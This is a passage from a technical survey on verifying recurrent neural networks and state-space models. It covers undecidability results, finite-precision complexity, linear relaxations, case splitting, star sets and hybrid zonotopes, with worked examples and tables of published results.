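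The difficulty is to fit an unlimited amount of memory into finitely many units. A Turing machine needs only a few counters that can grow without limit, and the network stores a count of s as the single number q = 1 − 2⁻ˢ. The counts 0, 1, 2 and 3 become 0, 0.5, 0.75 and 0.875. Each operation on the counter is then simple arithmetic:

| Operation | Computation | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Add one | q/2 + 1/2 | 0.75 becomes 0.875 |
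| Subtract one | 2q − 1 | 0.75 becomes 0.5 |
| Test for zero | σ(2q) | 0 if the count is zero, otherwise 1 |

The program must also choose which operation to perform, which seems to require multiplying q by a control signal. Siegelmann and Sontag avoid the multiplication. If c is 1 when the network should subtract and 0 when it should leave the counter alone, the update is

q′ = σ(σ(q) + σ(q + c − 1) − σ(c))

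With c = 0 the middle term vanishes and q stays as it is. With c = 1 the result is 2q − 1.

One unit can now take the value 1 to signal that the program has halted. A verifier that could always decide whether this unit ever reaches 1 could decide whether any given program halts, and Turing proved that no algorithm can do that. The 1991 construction used fewer than 100,000 units to simulate a universal machine, which can run any program. Siegelmann and Sontag (1992), in *On the Computational Power of Neural Nets*, reduced the number of units to about 1,000.

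*The Reachability Problem for Neural-Network Control Systems* (2024) shows that the problem stays undecidable for ReLU networks in a control loop, even with integer weights, a single starting state, a trivial environment and only one hidden layer. With integer weights, the states can't become ever finer fractions, so the unlimited memory here must come from numbers that grow without bound.

Accepting an approximate answer does not help either. Bournez and colleagues show that when the network can run for any number of steps, no algorithm can compute an output's lowest value to within an error of less than ¼. They also show that for horizons written out in full, the problem remains NP-complete for smooth activation functions such as tanh, even with a small tolerance.

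### What finite precision changes

The counter construction depends on exact arithmetic. If a unit keeps only 24 binary digits after the point, it has no separate value for a count of 25. Subtracting one from the count also doubles any rounding error. The four-unit networks of Bournez and colleagues multiply errors by four at each move along the tape, so simulating k moves accurately requires a precision of about 4⁻ᵏ.

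On a real computer, each number has a fixed number of bits, so the network has finitely many states and it becomes decidable whether any input sequence makes it accept. Alsmann and Lange (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Satisfiability in State Space Models*, work out how hard this question then is for state-space models, which are sequence models that update their state by a linear rule and apply nonlinear functions only to the results. The table gives the answers for diagonal models, where each entry of the state depends only on its own previous value and the current input.

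| Restriction | Difficulty |
|---|---|
| none | undecidable |
| number of bits grows with the logarithm of the sequence length | undecidable |
| sequence length at most n, n in unary | NP-complete |
| sequence length at most n, n in binary | at least PSPACE-hard, at most NEXPTIME |
| fixed number of bits (six or more) | PSPACE-complete |

PSPACE contains the problems that an algorithm can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, though possibly in exponential time. It includes all of NP.

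A linear update is enough for undecidability because, in this construction, the input sequence supplies a claimed run of the program. The model only has to keep the counters and check that each step is legal. After n steps a counter is at most n, so it fits in about log₂ n bits, which explains the second row.

The fixed-precision result relies on a short argument that also applies to RNNs. Suppose a sequence leads to a bad output, and the hidden state is the same after step i as after step j. Deleting the inputs between them leaves the rest of the run unchanged, so a shorter sequence leads to the same bad output. A verifier therefore never has to consider sequences much longer than the number of possible states. For seven units with 32 bits each, that number is 2²²⁴, or about 2.7 × 10⁶⁷. The problem is decidable, but trying every state is infeasible, so a practical verifier still needs invariants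 or approximations.

Computing the exact share of inputs that violate a property is harder still. *Probabilistic Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks for Single and Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* shows that this problem is #P-hard, meaning at least as hard as counting all the solutions of a logical formula. This holds even for a horizon of one step, where an RNN is just a feed-forward network.

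### Later searches for invariants

For agents in a control loop, Hosseini and colleagues prove that bounded properties are decidable and unbounded ones are not. Besides collecting reachable states from the starting state, which never ends on the leaky integrator, they use a second search that starts with all states in a bounded state space and applies the update repeatedly until every remaining state satisfies the property. Suppose the leaky integrator's state lies in [0, 100] and the property is s ≤ 20. One update maps this interval to [0, 91], the next to [0, 82.9], and after 21 updates the upper end is below 20. The property therefore holds from step 21 onwards, whatever the starting state. The verifier checks the first 20 steps separately from the real starting state, and the two parts together prove that the property always holds.

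This works because the effect of the unit's starting state fades over time. If the unit were a perfect integrator, that effect would persist and the intervals would never shrink. Bournez and colleagues similarly believe that networks which never expand distances between states would be easier to verify over long horizons, but they leave this as an open problem.

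## Image and stroke classifiers: approximation error over time steps

Whether errors grow or shrink from one step to the next also determines how well approximate methods work on sequence classifiers. These networks read an image slice by slice, a drawing one pen movement at a time, or a recording frame by frame, and output a class at the end. The property to verify is again robustness, which means that the network must output the same class for every sequence that stays within a small radius ε of a given example at each step.

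### Lines around a ReLU

A linear relaxation encloses an unstable ReLU between two straight lines. If the ReLU's input v has the computed range [l, u], Lin and Hong use

upper line: u(v − l)/(u − l)

lower line: uv/(u − l)

The upper line joins the ReLU's values at the two ends of the range, l and u, and the lower line runs parallel to it through the origin. The vertical gap between them is −lu/(u − l). For l = −0.04 and u = 0.09, this is 0.0036/0.13, or about 0.028. At v = 0 the ReLU returns 0, so the upper line is too high by the whole gap. At v = −0.04 the lower line is too low by the same amount and allows an output of −0.028, which no ReLU can produce. Doubling both l and u doubles the gap.

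These lines let the verifier bound an output by a linear function of the inputs. For an upper bound, it starts from the last hidden state and works backwards. It replaces each hidden unit with its upper line if the unit's weight is positive and its lower line if the weight is negative, which gives a linear expression in the previous hidden state and the current input. It repeats this at each earlier step until only inputs remain. If each input can move a Euclidean distance of at most ε, the expression's maximum is its value at the example plus, for each step, ε times the Euclidean norm of that step's coefficient vector. The verifier computes the ranges [l, u] in the same way, beginning with the first step.

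In the first section's doubling example, where both units start at the same x, substituting back one step gives exactly zero. The verifier therefore draws no lines, and all later steps are exact too.

Errors appear once an unstable ReLU stands between x and the two units. Suppose a and b both start as ReLU(x), with x in [−0.04, 0.09]. They are still equal, so one update still sends both to 0. But to bound 2a − 2b from above, the verifier uses the upper line for a and the lower line for b. These differ by 0.028, so it gets 0.055 instead of 0. The upper bound on a then develops like this:

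| Step | True value of a | Backward substitution | Interval arithmetic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.055 | 0.18 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.17 | 0.36 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.72 |
| 4 | 0 | 1.50 | 1.44 |
| 5 | 0 | 4.49 | 2.88 |

The error from backward substitution triples at each step. The weights double the existing error. The inflated range also makes a ReLU look unstable, although its true input is exactly 0, so the verifier bounds it with another pair of lines, and the gap between them adds more error. From the fourth step on, the bounds are looser than those from plain interval arithmetic. A verifier can avoid this by computing both sets of bounds and keeping the tighter one.

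All of this comes from the gaps at the start. If the verifier splits the range of x at zero and treats the halves separately, a and b both equal x in one half and 0 in the other, and every later bound is exactly 0. A split at the third step would not remove the errors from the earlier steps.

### Planes for gated networks

Long short-term memory networks (LSTMs), a widely used kind of RNN, carry a second vector, the cell state c, alongside the hidden state h:

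c = f · c_old + i · g

h = o · tanh(c)

Here f, i and o are gates, numbers between 0 and 1 that the network computes from the current input and the old hidden state. They control how much of the old cell state the network keeps, how much of the new content g it adds, and how much it outputs. Each of the three products combines two uncertain quantities, so for every unit and time step the verifier has to enclose three curved surfaces, each between two planes.

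Ko, Lyu and colleagues (2019) say in *POPQORN* that they were the first to certify the robustness of RNNs, including LSTMs. Their tool finds the planes by gradient descent and then searches for the largest ε, or radius, at which the proof succeeds. They tested it on handwritten digits cut into 4, 7 or 14 slices. The table gives average radii for ordinary RNNs with 32 hidden units. The last two columns multiply the radius by the square root of the number of slices, which is how far the whole image moves if every slice moves by ε.

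| Slices | Certified radius | Attack radius | Attack ÷ certified | Certified, whole image | Attack, whole image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.203 | 1.377 | 6.8 | 0.41 | 2.75 |
| 7 | 0.105 | 1.030 | 9.9 | 0.28 | 2.73 |
| 14 | 0.049 | 0.758 | 15.4 | 0.18 | 2.84 |

The attack radius is the size of a change that did alter the answer, so each network's true limit lies between the certified radius and the attack radius. Measured over the whole image, the attack radius was about the same with 14 slices as with 4, while the certified radius fell by more than half. This suggests that most of the decline comes from the approximation and not from more fragile networks. The evidence is imperfect because attacks can miss smaller harmful changes, and the whole-image figure for attacks is an upper limit based on the most altered slice. For LSTMs of the same size, the ratio of attack radius to certified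 radius rose from 5.7 to 15.3. Certifying 1,000 inputs for LSTMs on a server with 16 graphics processors took about four hours with 4 slices and a day with 14.

Ko and colleagues also certified pen-stroke classifiers against changes to a single pen movement. They could certify larger changes to later movements, which they attribute to the drawing itself, since an early change moves every later point. Ryou, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Scalable Polyhedral Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks*, found the same pattern for slices of an image, where changing one slice does not move the others. They attribute it to the verification method, because approximation error from the first slice passes through all later steps, while error from the last slice affects only the final step. A small certified radius at an early step is therefore weak evidence that the network is especially sensitive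 there.

Their tool, Prover, also finds the planes faster. For a lower plane, it samples 100 points on the surface, solves a small linear program for the plane that fits most closely beneath them, and then lowers this plane by the maximum amount it rises above the surface, which it calculates exactly. A more precise mode uses a weighted average of five such planes. Any such average also stays below the surface, so gradient descent can adjust the weights to improve the final result while keeping the proof sound. In a worked example with a single LSTM cell, using the individually tightest planes gave a lower bound of −0.11 on the correct class's lead over its rival. Adjusting the weights raised this bound to 0.01, which proved that the correct class leads.

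When only the first of seven slices could change, POPQORN took 2,160 seconds per example. Prover took 65 seconds with fixed planes and 348 with adjusted ones. The next table shows the share of 100 digits that Prover certified when every pixel could change by 0.01.

| Slices | LSTM layers | Units per layer | Certified, fixed planes | Certified, adjusted planes | Time, adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
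| 4 | 1 | 32 | 89% | 91% | 14.5 s |
| 4 | 1 | 128 | 95% | 95% | 52.4 s |
| 4 | 3 | 32 | 65% | 95% | 43.1 s |
| 7 | 1 | 32 | 56% | 63% | 32.1 s |

The permitted changes to the image are the same with four slices as with seven, so the size of the input set cannot explain the difference. Quadrupling the number of units did not reduce the share of proofs, but adding three steps reduced it by 28 percentage points. Adjusting the planes made up for extra layers but only partly for extra steps. Each row describes a separately trained network, so some of the differences may come from training.

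Ryou and colleagues tested Prover on recordings of spoken digits that averaged 14.7 frames, about the same length as POPQORN's longest sequences. With noise limited to −80 decibels, meaning that no sample changed by more than one ten-thousandth of the loudest sample, Prover with fixed planes certified 70% of the recordings. The share fell to 20% when they used intervals instead of planes for the audio processing that precedes the network, where approximation errors carry into every time step.

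Du, Ji and colleagues (2021), in *Cert-RNN*, focused on language processing and used certification to identify the word in a sentence to which a classifier is most sensitive. Mohammadinejad, Paulsen and colleagues (2020), in *DiffRNN*, bounded the difference between the outputs of two networks with the same structure, such as an LSTM before and after an engineer rounds its weights to save memory. When they compared two identical networks, whose outputs always differ by 0, POPQORN could not prove that the difference stays below a limit smaller than 2.0, while DiffRNN could prove it for every positive limit. They report that DiffRNN's bounds were on average 2.73 times as accurate as POPQORN's and its computation 60% faster.

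### Splitting the most influential units

Lin and Hong start from POPQORN's bounds and split cases only where the proof fails. Their tool picks an unstable ReLU and splits its input range at zero. The ReLU then equals its input v in one branch and 0 in the other, so neither branch needs linear bounds to approximate it. The tool recomputes the bounds for all later steps in each branch. If the proof succeeds in both branches, the property holds. Otherwise, the tool splits another unit.

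Splitting every unit would take too long, since a network with 32 units has up to 1,024 unstable ReLUs over 32 steps. The tool scores them with SHAP, a standard method for attributing a network's output to its parts, and selects the five that most influence the correct class's score. It splits these from earliest to latest, because an early split can tighten more of the later ranges.

In Lin and Hong's illustration, a unit at step 1 has the range [−0.04, 0.09] and a unit at step 2 has the range [−0.02, 0.05]. The later unit's approximation error is about 0.014, half that of the earlier unit, and it passes through fewer steps. Before any split, the correct class scores at least 0.18 and its strongest rival at most 0.21, so the proof fails. Splitting the earlier unit changes these bounds to 0.23 and 0.19 in one branch and to 0.27 and 0.17 in the other. The proof then succeeds in both branches,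 and the tool doesn't need to split the later unit.

The published formulas lose some of the benefit of splitting because they compute the output bounds in each branch over all permitted inputs, including those that belong to the other branch. In the branch where the ReLU equals v, the calculation therefore still allows v to be −0.04, a looser lower bound than the −0.028 before the split. Adding the condition v ≥ 0 to the calculation would prevent this.

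Comparing the lowest score of one class with the highest score of another also loses information. Suppose the correct class scores 5x + 2 and its rival 4x, with x in [−1, 1]. The correct class always leads by at least 1, but the separate ranges, [−3, 7] and [−4, 4], overlap. Splitting ReLUs would not fix this, because the example contains none. Prover avoids the problem by directly bounding the difference between the two scores.

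### What happens on longer sequences

Lin and Hong trained ReLU and tanh networks with 16, 32, 64 and 128 hidden units to classify either CIFAR-10 photographs, split into 8 to 32 pieces, or pen strokes of 30 to 45 steps. Each test used 50 inputs. For each input, they raised the radius from 0.005 towards 0.1 in steps of 0.001 until the unrefined method failed, then counted the input as recovered if refinement succeeded at that radius.

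A recovery can therefore mean a gain of only 0.001 in the certified radius, and the counts do not show what share of inputs was certified at a fixed radius before and after refinement. The unrefined method reached the largest radius, 0.1, in only 13 of 3,200 cases. The table shows the percentage of failures that refinement recovered, for the networks with 16, 32 and 64 units combined.

| Input | Steps | ReLU | tanh |
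|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs | 8 | 64% | 62% |
| Photographs | 12 | 42% | 51% |
| Photographs | 24 | 31% | 30% |
| Photographs | 32 | 31% | 20% |
| Pen strokes | 30 | 36% | 39% |
| Pen strokes | 35 | 25% | 24% |
| Pen strokes | 40 | 25% | 17% |
| Pen strokes | 45 | 13% | 21% |

Recovery falls as sequences get longer, except in one case for tanh at 45 steps. Lin and Hong attribute the decline to the fixed limit on splits, while error accumulates with every step. The tool makes at most 31 splits, enough for a complete tree over five units. Five units are 4% of the ReLUs in a network with 16 units and 8 steps, but only 0.2% in one with 64 units and 45 steps.

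The trend thus mainly reflects the limits of a fixed number of splits. Most of the inputs that refinement failed to recover are probably robust at the radius tested, because it is just above the certified radius and attacks on POPQORN's networks needed changes 6 to 15 times larger than the certified radius. Allowing more splits for longer sequences might recover more of these inputs, but each additional unit split can double the number of branches.

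Refinement also recovered fewer failures in wider networks, especially those using tanh. On pen strokes, it recovered 89 of 200 failures in tanh networks with 16 units but only 4 of 200 in those with 128. For ReLU networks of the same widths, the number recovered fell from 53 to 17. Splitting a tanh only tightens its linear bounds, whereas splitting a ReLU at zero makes them exact.

For LSTMs, the tool instead chooses the split point that leaves the smallest area between the lines, since zero has no special role for a smooth function. These networks had 4 to 32 units and read digits in up to seven slices:

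| Slices | Certified at all radii without refinement | Failures recovered |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73 of 200 | 55% |
| 2 | 24 of 200 | 64% |
| 4 | 0 of 200 | 45% |
| 7 | 0 of 200 | 21% |

Part of the drop in the middle column occurs because the input set grows with the number of slices. The radius applies to each slice, so at a radius of 0.1 the whole image can change by up to 0.1 with one slice and 0.26 with seven.

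Refinement took longer than the unrefined method at every sequence length, and tanh networks took longer than ReLU networks because each branch needs new lines to bound the tanh. Scoring the units also took longer for longer sequences, but checking the branches took the most computation. A complete tree of 31 splits has 62 branches, and each needs new bounds for every step after its split.

### Keeping errors from growing

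Certified training tries to keep the bounds tight in the first place by adding them to the training loss. According to *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026), interval arithmetic is at the core of all recent leading methods, even though linear relaxations usually give tighter bounds, as *Position* (2025) points out. If r is the vector of half-widths of the hidden units' intervals and each input number can change by ε, the half-widths before the next ReLU are

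|W| r + |U| ε

where the bars make every weight positive and ε stands for a vector with that value in every entry. A feed-forward network can balance a layer that widens intervals with another that narrows them. An RNN applies the same |W| at every step, so training for long sequences has to stop repeated multiplication by |W| from widening the intervals. This favours networks that forget, as the leaky integrator does.

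Many time steps alone don't make bounds loose, though. Interval arithmetic settled most of the Property 1 ranges over 100 steps on the decision-making network, which was trained to have stable ReLUs.

A verifier can also bound the Lipschitz constant of the whole unrolled network, which is the largest factor by which the network can magnify a change in its input. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification for Recurrent Neural Networks via Convex Relaxation* does this with semidefinite programming, a form of convex optimisation. On a simulated system of tanks, the bounds stayed reasonably tight as the sequences got longer, and adding known limits on the inputs improved them only modestly. Errors in the starting state mattered more than engineers often assume.

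State-space models avoid some of these errors because their state update is linear. Backward substitution through time is therefore exact within a layer, and approximation error arises only between layers. In selective state-space models, however, the input also changes the update rule, which reintroduces products like those in an LSTM. *A Log-Timescale Perturbation Bound for Selective State Space Models* (2026) presents a perturbation bound for these models that applies at every sequence length.

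## Propagating sets of states: star sets and hybrid zonotopes

The polytope propagation that Zhang and colleagues used on the decision-making network never builds the unrolled network, but it has to list the faces and corners of every polytope. Star sets and hybrid zonotopes avoid these lists by storing a formula that generates the points of a set. One step of the network changes this formula in a simple way.

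### Star sets

A star set consists of a centre c, directions v₁, …, vₘ and linear constraints on the coefficients α₁, …, αₘ. It contains every point

c + α₁v₁ + … + αₘvₘ

whose coefficients satisfy the constraints. Every bounded polytope has such a description. One step of an RNN takes three operations:

- **Old state:** multiply the centre and the directions by W and add b to the centre. The constraints stay the same.
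- **New input:** the permitted inputs form a star set too. After multiplying it by U, add its centre to the first one and append its directions and constraints.
- **ReLU:** if the input to a ReLU can have either sign, split the star in two. Each half gains one constraint, and in the inactive half that coordinate becomes 0 in the centre and in every direction.

None of these operations needs the set's corners or faces, which is why the *NNV* toolbox paper (2020) describes star sets as much faster than polytopes.

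Take the toy network hₜ = ReLU(hₜ₋₁ + xₜ) with inputs between −3 and 3. Each input is xₜ = 3αₜ, with αₜ between −1 and 1. After two steps there are four stars:

| First ReLU | Second ReLU | h₂ | Added constraints |
|---|---|---|---|
| active | active | 3α₁ + 3α₂ | α₁ ≥ 0, α₁ + α₂ ≥ 0 |
| active | inactive | 0 | α₁ ≥ 0, α₁ + α₂ ≤ 0 |
| inactive | active | 3α₂ | α₁ ≤ 0, α₂ ≥ 0 |
| inactive | inactive | 0 | α₁ ≤ 0, α₂ ≤ 0 |

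The coefficients still represent the inputs. If outputs above 5 violate the property, only the first row can produce a violation, and it does so exactly when x₁ + x₂ > 5. The verifier therefore finds every violating input sequence, not just one counterexample.

The table also shows that the number of stars in the exact method doubles at each step and passes a million at step 20, even though the reachable set after t steps is just the interval from 0 to 3t. *Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks with Star Reachability* (Tran, Choi and colleagues, 2023) proves a worst-case bound of 2^(Tn+p) stars for T steps, n hidden units and p outputs.

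The alternative to splitting is to relax the ReLU. If its input v has the range [l, u], the verifier adds a new coefficient β for its output, with the constraints

β ≥ 0

β ≥ v

β ≤ u(v − l)/(u − l)

Approximate star methods enclose the graph of each unstable ReLU in a triangle of area −lu/2, half the area between the parallel lines of the previous section. The result is still a single star, but each unstable ReLU adds a coefficient and three constraints.

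Shared coefficients preserve relations between units, so in the first section's doubling example, 2a − 2b cancels to exactly 0. Relaxation can lose such relations because each relaxed unit gets its own β.

The verifier can find l and u precisely with linear programs or estimate them quickly from the ranges of the coefficients. Tran and colleagues let the user choose how many ReLUs get only the quick estimate, and they intend the linear programs for the ReLUs with the largest triangles. But their printed score, u(u − l)/2, is the area of a larger triangle and can reverse the ranking. For example, a ReLU with range [−1, 4] scores 10 and one with range [−4, 2] scores 6, although the true areas are 2 and 4. A reversed ranking can make the result looser but not unsound.

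### Exact star sets on a speaker-recognition network

Tran and colleagues tested the method on the networks of Jacoby and colleagues, with the same 25 input vectors and the same limit of 0.01 on each change. They ran the exact version on the smallest network, which has one recurrent layer. The table gives the number of stars for five of the inputs:

| Input | 5 steps | 10 steps | 15 steps | 20 steps | Time at 20 steps |
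|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.02 s |
| 17 | 2 | 6 | 16 | 36 | 0.47 s |
| 10 | 4 | 32 | 128 | 1,024 | 22.4 s |
| 21 | 2 | 26 | 288 | 3,194 | 161.9 s |
| 24 | 3 | 34 | 377 | 4,181 | 377.5 s |

The network, the horizon and the size of the permitted changes are the same in every row. For ten of the 25 inputs, a single star remained after 20 steps, so no ReLU could switch between active and inactive, and depth was no obstacle. Inputs 21 and 24 together took 87% of the total time at that horizon.

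The counts for input 24 are Fibonacci numbers, each five places further along the sequence than the one before, so the number of stars grows by a factor of about 1.6 per step. A single ReLU that can be active or inactive, but never inactive for two steps in a row, would produce such a sequence. The growth is still exponential, but far below the worst case. On average, the exact method was about ten times as fast as RNSVerify at 20 steps.

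It also contradicted earlier results. Tran and colleagues found counterexamples for 12 of the 25 inputs at 20 steps, whereas RnnVerify, the invariant-based tool of Jacoby and colleagues, had reported proofs for all 25. RnnVerify still reported 25 proofs when Tran and colleagues allowed changes of up to 1, a hundred times the original limit, which points to a fault in the tool. However, the two groups checked slightly different properties. Jacoby and colleagues compared the correct speaker only with the runner-up, while Tran and colleagues required it to outscore all 19 others. RNSVerify, which is complete, had also proved every property in the original comparison. The different properties could therefore explain some of the counterexamples, but they hardly explain the proofs at a limit of 1.

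### Approximate star sets against invariants

Tran and colleagues used the relaxation on the six larger speaker networks. The table shows how many of the 25 properties each method proved at 20 steps, with the average time. "Quick" means every range was an estimate.

| Memory units | RnnVerify | Star sets | Star sets, quick |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 25 (5.0 s) | 23 (0.08 s) | 23 (0.05 s) |
| 2 + 2 | 25 (8.3 s) | 9 (91.7 s) | 6 (0.28 s) |
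| 4 | 12 (150.8 s) | 25 (0.13 s) | 24 (0.05 s) |
| 4 + 2 | 15 (14.1 s) | 18 (14.3 s) | 15 (0.33 s) |
| 4 + 4 | 8 (2.6 s) | 21 (509.0 s) | 12 (0.43 s) |
| 8 | 2 (14.4 s) | 17 (10.6 s) | 9 (0.07 s) |

Star sets did best on the network with eight memory units, where RnnVerify did worst. They proved 17 properties and RnnVerify proved 2, probably because star sets record how the units depend on each other, while RnnVerify bounds each unit separately. On the 2 + 2 network, star sets proved far fewer properties than RnnVerify's 25, but some of those 25 proofs may be wrong, given the dispute over RnnVerify.

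Over all horizons, star sets proved 2,463 of the 2,850 properties, about 28% more than RnnVerify's 1,918. The RnnVerify figure is the sum of the counts that Tran and colleagues list, and it nearly matches the 1,919 that Jacoby and colleagues reported. Tran and colleagues instead give RnnVerify's total as 2,191 and their own improvement as 12.5%.

Their abstract describes the approximate method as 100 to 5,000 times faster than earlier tools. That speedup holds for some of the networks but not for those with many unstable ReLUs. On the 4 + 4 network, the average time rose from 0.07 seconds at five steps to about 4 seconds at ten steps and 509 seconds at 20, because each linear program contains the coefficients and constraints from all earlier steps. Estimating every range keeps the time below half a second but loses nine of the 21 proofs.

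According to the NNV tutorial *Recurrent Neural Networks*, users can likewise expect more "unknown" answers at 20 steps than at five, because approximation error accumulates. The latest version of NNV also accepts sequences of varying length and takes the union of the reachable sets at every permitted length.

### Sparse star sets

Memory is also a limit. A speaker network reads 40 numbers per step, so after 20 steps a star has 800 coefficients for the inputs alone. Tran, Choi and colleagues introduce sparse star sets in *StarV*, a later tool. These sets drop directions that depend on others and store the constraints in a compressed format that skips zeros. The user can also reduce the number of coefficients according to how many layers ago they entered the set. This limits how much history the set carries but loses relations between early and late values.

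The sparse-star experiments used two gated networks that classify handwritten digits: an LSTM and a gated recurrent unit (GRU), a similar design with fewer gates. Linear programs gave the most proofs. Among the sparse-star settings, the strongest reduction combined with quick estimates gave the fewest proofs but used less memory. The sequences had only two steps, so the test gives little evidence about growth over time.

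### Hybrid zonotopes

A list of stars grows with every split. Zhang and Xu keep everything in one object, the hybrid zonotope, which contains the points

c + ξ₁g₁ + ξ₂g₂ + … + δ₁d₁ + δ₂d₂ + …

Each ξ can take any value from −1 to 1, each δ is either −1 or 1, and linear equations can link them. The directions g are called continuous generators, and the directions d are called binary generators. In one dimension, 0.5ξ + 2δ describes two separate intervals, [−2.5, −1.5] and [1.5, 2.5]. With N binary generators, one hybrid zonotope can represent up to 2^N polytopes.

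A ReLU that would split a star therefore adds only one binary generator to a hybrid zonotope. The verifier still has to handle the cases when it checks whether the hybrid zonotope contains a bad state, because it must solve a mixed-integer program with the same N binaries, much as in the unrolled encodings of the agent's controller.

Zhang and Xu study closed loops in which one RNN models the physical system and another controls it. They stack the two into a single RNN whose output becomes its next input. As with the pendulum, the proofs apply to a learned model of the system.

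In this setting, the input and the old hidden state both depend on the starting state. Zhang and Xu therefore keep a joint set of both, in which shared coefficients ensure that each pair comes from the same starting state. Tran and colleagues instead add a new input set at each step, which is exact when each input is independent of the past but here would combine inputs and hidden states from different runs.

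### State-pair sets and backward reachability

The result of this construction is the state-pair set, which contains every pair (x₁, xₜ) of a starting state and the state it leads to at step t. A loop with one unit shows how it works:

xₜ₊₁ = ReLU(2xₜ − 1), with x₁ in [0, 1]

Two updates give x₃ = ReLU(4x₁ − 3). The state-pair set at step 3 consists of a flat segment from (0, 0) to (0.75, 0) and a rising one from there to (1, 1). It answers questions in both directions:

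- **Forward:** where can a run be at step 3 if it starts in [0.6, 0.8]? Keep the pairs whose first entry lies in this range and read off the second entries. The answer is [0, 0.2].
- **Backward:** which starts lead to a state of at least 0.5 at step 3? Keep the pairs whose second entry is at least 0.5 and read off the first entries. The answer is [0.875, 1].

Backward sets show which starting states are dangerous. In *Hybrid Zonotope-Based Backward Reachability Analysis for Neural Feedback Systems*, Zhang, Zhang and Xu (2024), from the same research group, had already used hybrid zonotopes to over-approximate these sets for other control loops with nonlinear physical models. Zhang and Xu believe their theorem is the first to give both forward and backward sets for closed-loop RNNs, although exact star sets already recover all violating inputs of an RNN outside a control loop.

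For a plain safety proof, they recommend the forward direction because the set of starting states is usually much smaller than the whole domain. In the one-unit loop, starting states in [0.9, 1] keep the ReLU active through the first three updates, whereas over the whole domain [0, 1] the ReLU is unstable at every update.

### How the set grows

Let N be the number of unstable ReLUs in all the steps so far. Compared with the set of starting states, the state-pair set has

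4N more continuous generators

N more binary generators

3N more constraints

Stable ReLUs add nothing to the set's description, because their update is linear and only changes the existing generators. The verifier needs a range for each ReLU to determine which are stable, and Zhang and Xu compute these ranges with CROWN, a fast bound-propagation method. Loose ranges can make the description larger than necessary, but the set remains exact.

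In the one-unit loop, the interval [0, 1] has one generator. At step 100 the ReLU has been unstable 99 times, so the set has 397 continuous generators, 99 binary generators and 297 constraints. The set is still only two line segments, because xₜ = ReLU(2^(t−1)(x₁ − 1) + 1), but its representation keeps the generators and constraints added at every earlier step.

To limit the size, the user can set a cap on the number of binary generators. The tool ranks the unstable ReLUs of all layers and steps by the area of their triangles, −lu/2. It encodes those with the largest triangles exactly, up to the cap, and relaxes the rest. A higher cap never gives a looser set, as the backward question from the one-unit loop illustrates:

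| ReLUs encoded exactly | Starts that may lead to x₃ ≥ 0.5 |
|---|---|
| 0 | [0.5, 1] |
| 1 | [0.75, 1] |
| 2 | [0.875, 1] |

Unlike Lin and Hong's refinement, the ranking doesn't consider how strongly a unit affects the final result. A large triangle may hardly matter if the unit's outgoing weights are small. Zhang and Xu note that other rankings would fit into their method.

The cap limits only the number of binary generators. A relaxed ReLU adds five continuous generators instead of four and still adds three constraints. With a cap of B below N, the set gains 5N − B continuous generators and 3N constraints, so both keep growing with the horizon.

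### The two-cart example

The main test uses two carts connected by springs and dampers. An RNN with four memory units models the carts, and another with eight imitates a conventional controller. Each step lasts 0.1 seconds. The carts' positions start in [−1.5, −1] and [0.5, 1], and both velocities start in [0.25, 0.5]. Zhang and Xu report the number of unstable ReLUs. The other columns follow from the formula, with four generators for the starting box.

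| Step | Unstable ReLUs | Continuous generators | Constraints | Polytopes, at most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 16 | 9 | 8 |
| 3 | 5 | 24 | 15 | 32 |
| 4 | 6 | 28 | 18 | 64 |
| 5 | 9 | 40 | 27 | 512 |

Only 9 of the 48 hidden ReLUs in these four updates were unstable. With a cap of two binaries, the set at step 5 represented at most four polytopes but had 47 continuous generators. The capped sets contained the exact ones, as the theory requires, and were visibly larger. In a smaller example with ten hidden units, the set at step 5 shrank steadily as the cap rose through five values.

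Zhang and Xu also chose an unsafe region and computed all starting states that reach it at step 5. They then combined this set with the sets that follow from it at each later step. As written, the combination allows any state from one step to follow any state from the step before, so it includes sequences that are not runs of the system. Running the network from a chosen starting state would give a real run. The unsafe region also contains negative velocities, which a network with a ReLU on its last layer, as in the paper's definitions, could never output, so the example presumably uses a linear output.

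These experiments cover 0.4 seconds of motion. They show that the construction works, but Zhang and Xu report no run times, so the experiments don't show how its speed compares with that of star sets or unrolling. Zhang and Xu name computational efficiency as future work.

### What stops the growth

Both groups describe their methods as working "without unrolling". The methods do avoid building a copied network, and they reuse the set from one step to compute the next. But N is the total number of unstable ReLUs over all steps, so if each step adds two, N is about 200 after 100 steps. The resulting hybrid zonotope is much like Hosseini and Lomuscio's encoding, which has one network copy per step, but with the stable ReLUs already eliminated. With exact star sets, the same growth produces a longer list of sets.

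No representation can avoid this on every network and stay easy to query, unless NP-complete problems can be solved quickly. Bournez and colleagues prove that a bounded-time problem with the same form as a closed loop is NP-complete. In their problem, a network maps a unit cube into itself, and linear inequalities define the starting region and the target.

The growth stops when the ReLUs stay stable. Training can encourage this, but it lowers accuracy somewhat. A smaller set of starting states can also help, but the proof then covers fewer cases. In a network that amplifies differences, even a small set eventually becomes wide. In the one-unit loop, for example, starting states in [0.9, 1] make the ReLU unstable at the fourth update.

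Relaxation removes the case splits, but constraints still accumulate. To limit them too, a verifier must either drop old relations, as sparse stars can do, or replace the set with a simpler one that encloses it. Both options make some true properties unprovable.

An inductive invariant removes the dependence on the horizon. (Tran and colleagues also call their reachable sets invariants, but those sets gain constraints at every step and cover only the steps computed.) For the one-unit loop, a single check shows that [0, 1] maps into itself, so the state stays in this interval forever. But this invariant doesn't relate later states to the starting state, so it cannot be used to answer the backward question about step 3. It also could not prove that the state stays below 0.9. For that property, the verifier would have to find another invariant for a smaller set of starts.

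## Small networks with random inputs: verifying probabilities

Reachable sets include a state even if the inputs that lead to it are very improbable. If the inputs come from a known distribution, a verifier can instead assess how probable it is that the property holds. The distribution is then part of the claim. In their work on the decision-making network, Zhang and colleagues used the distribution only to help choose which ranges to test.

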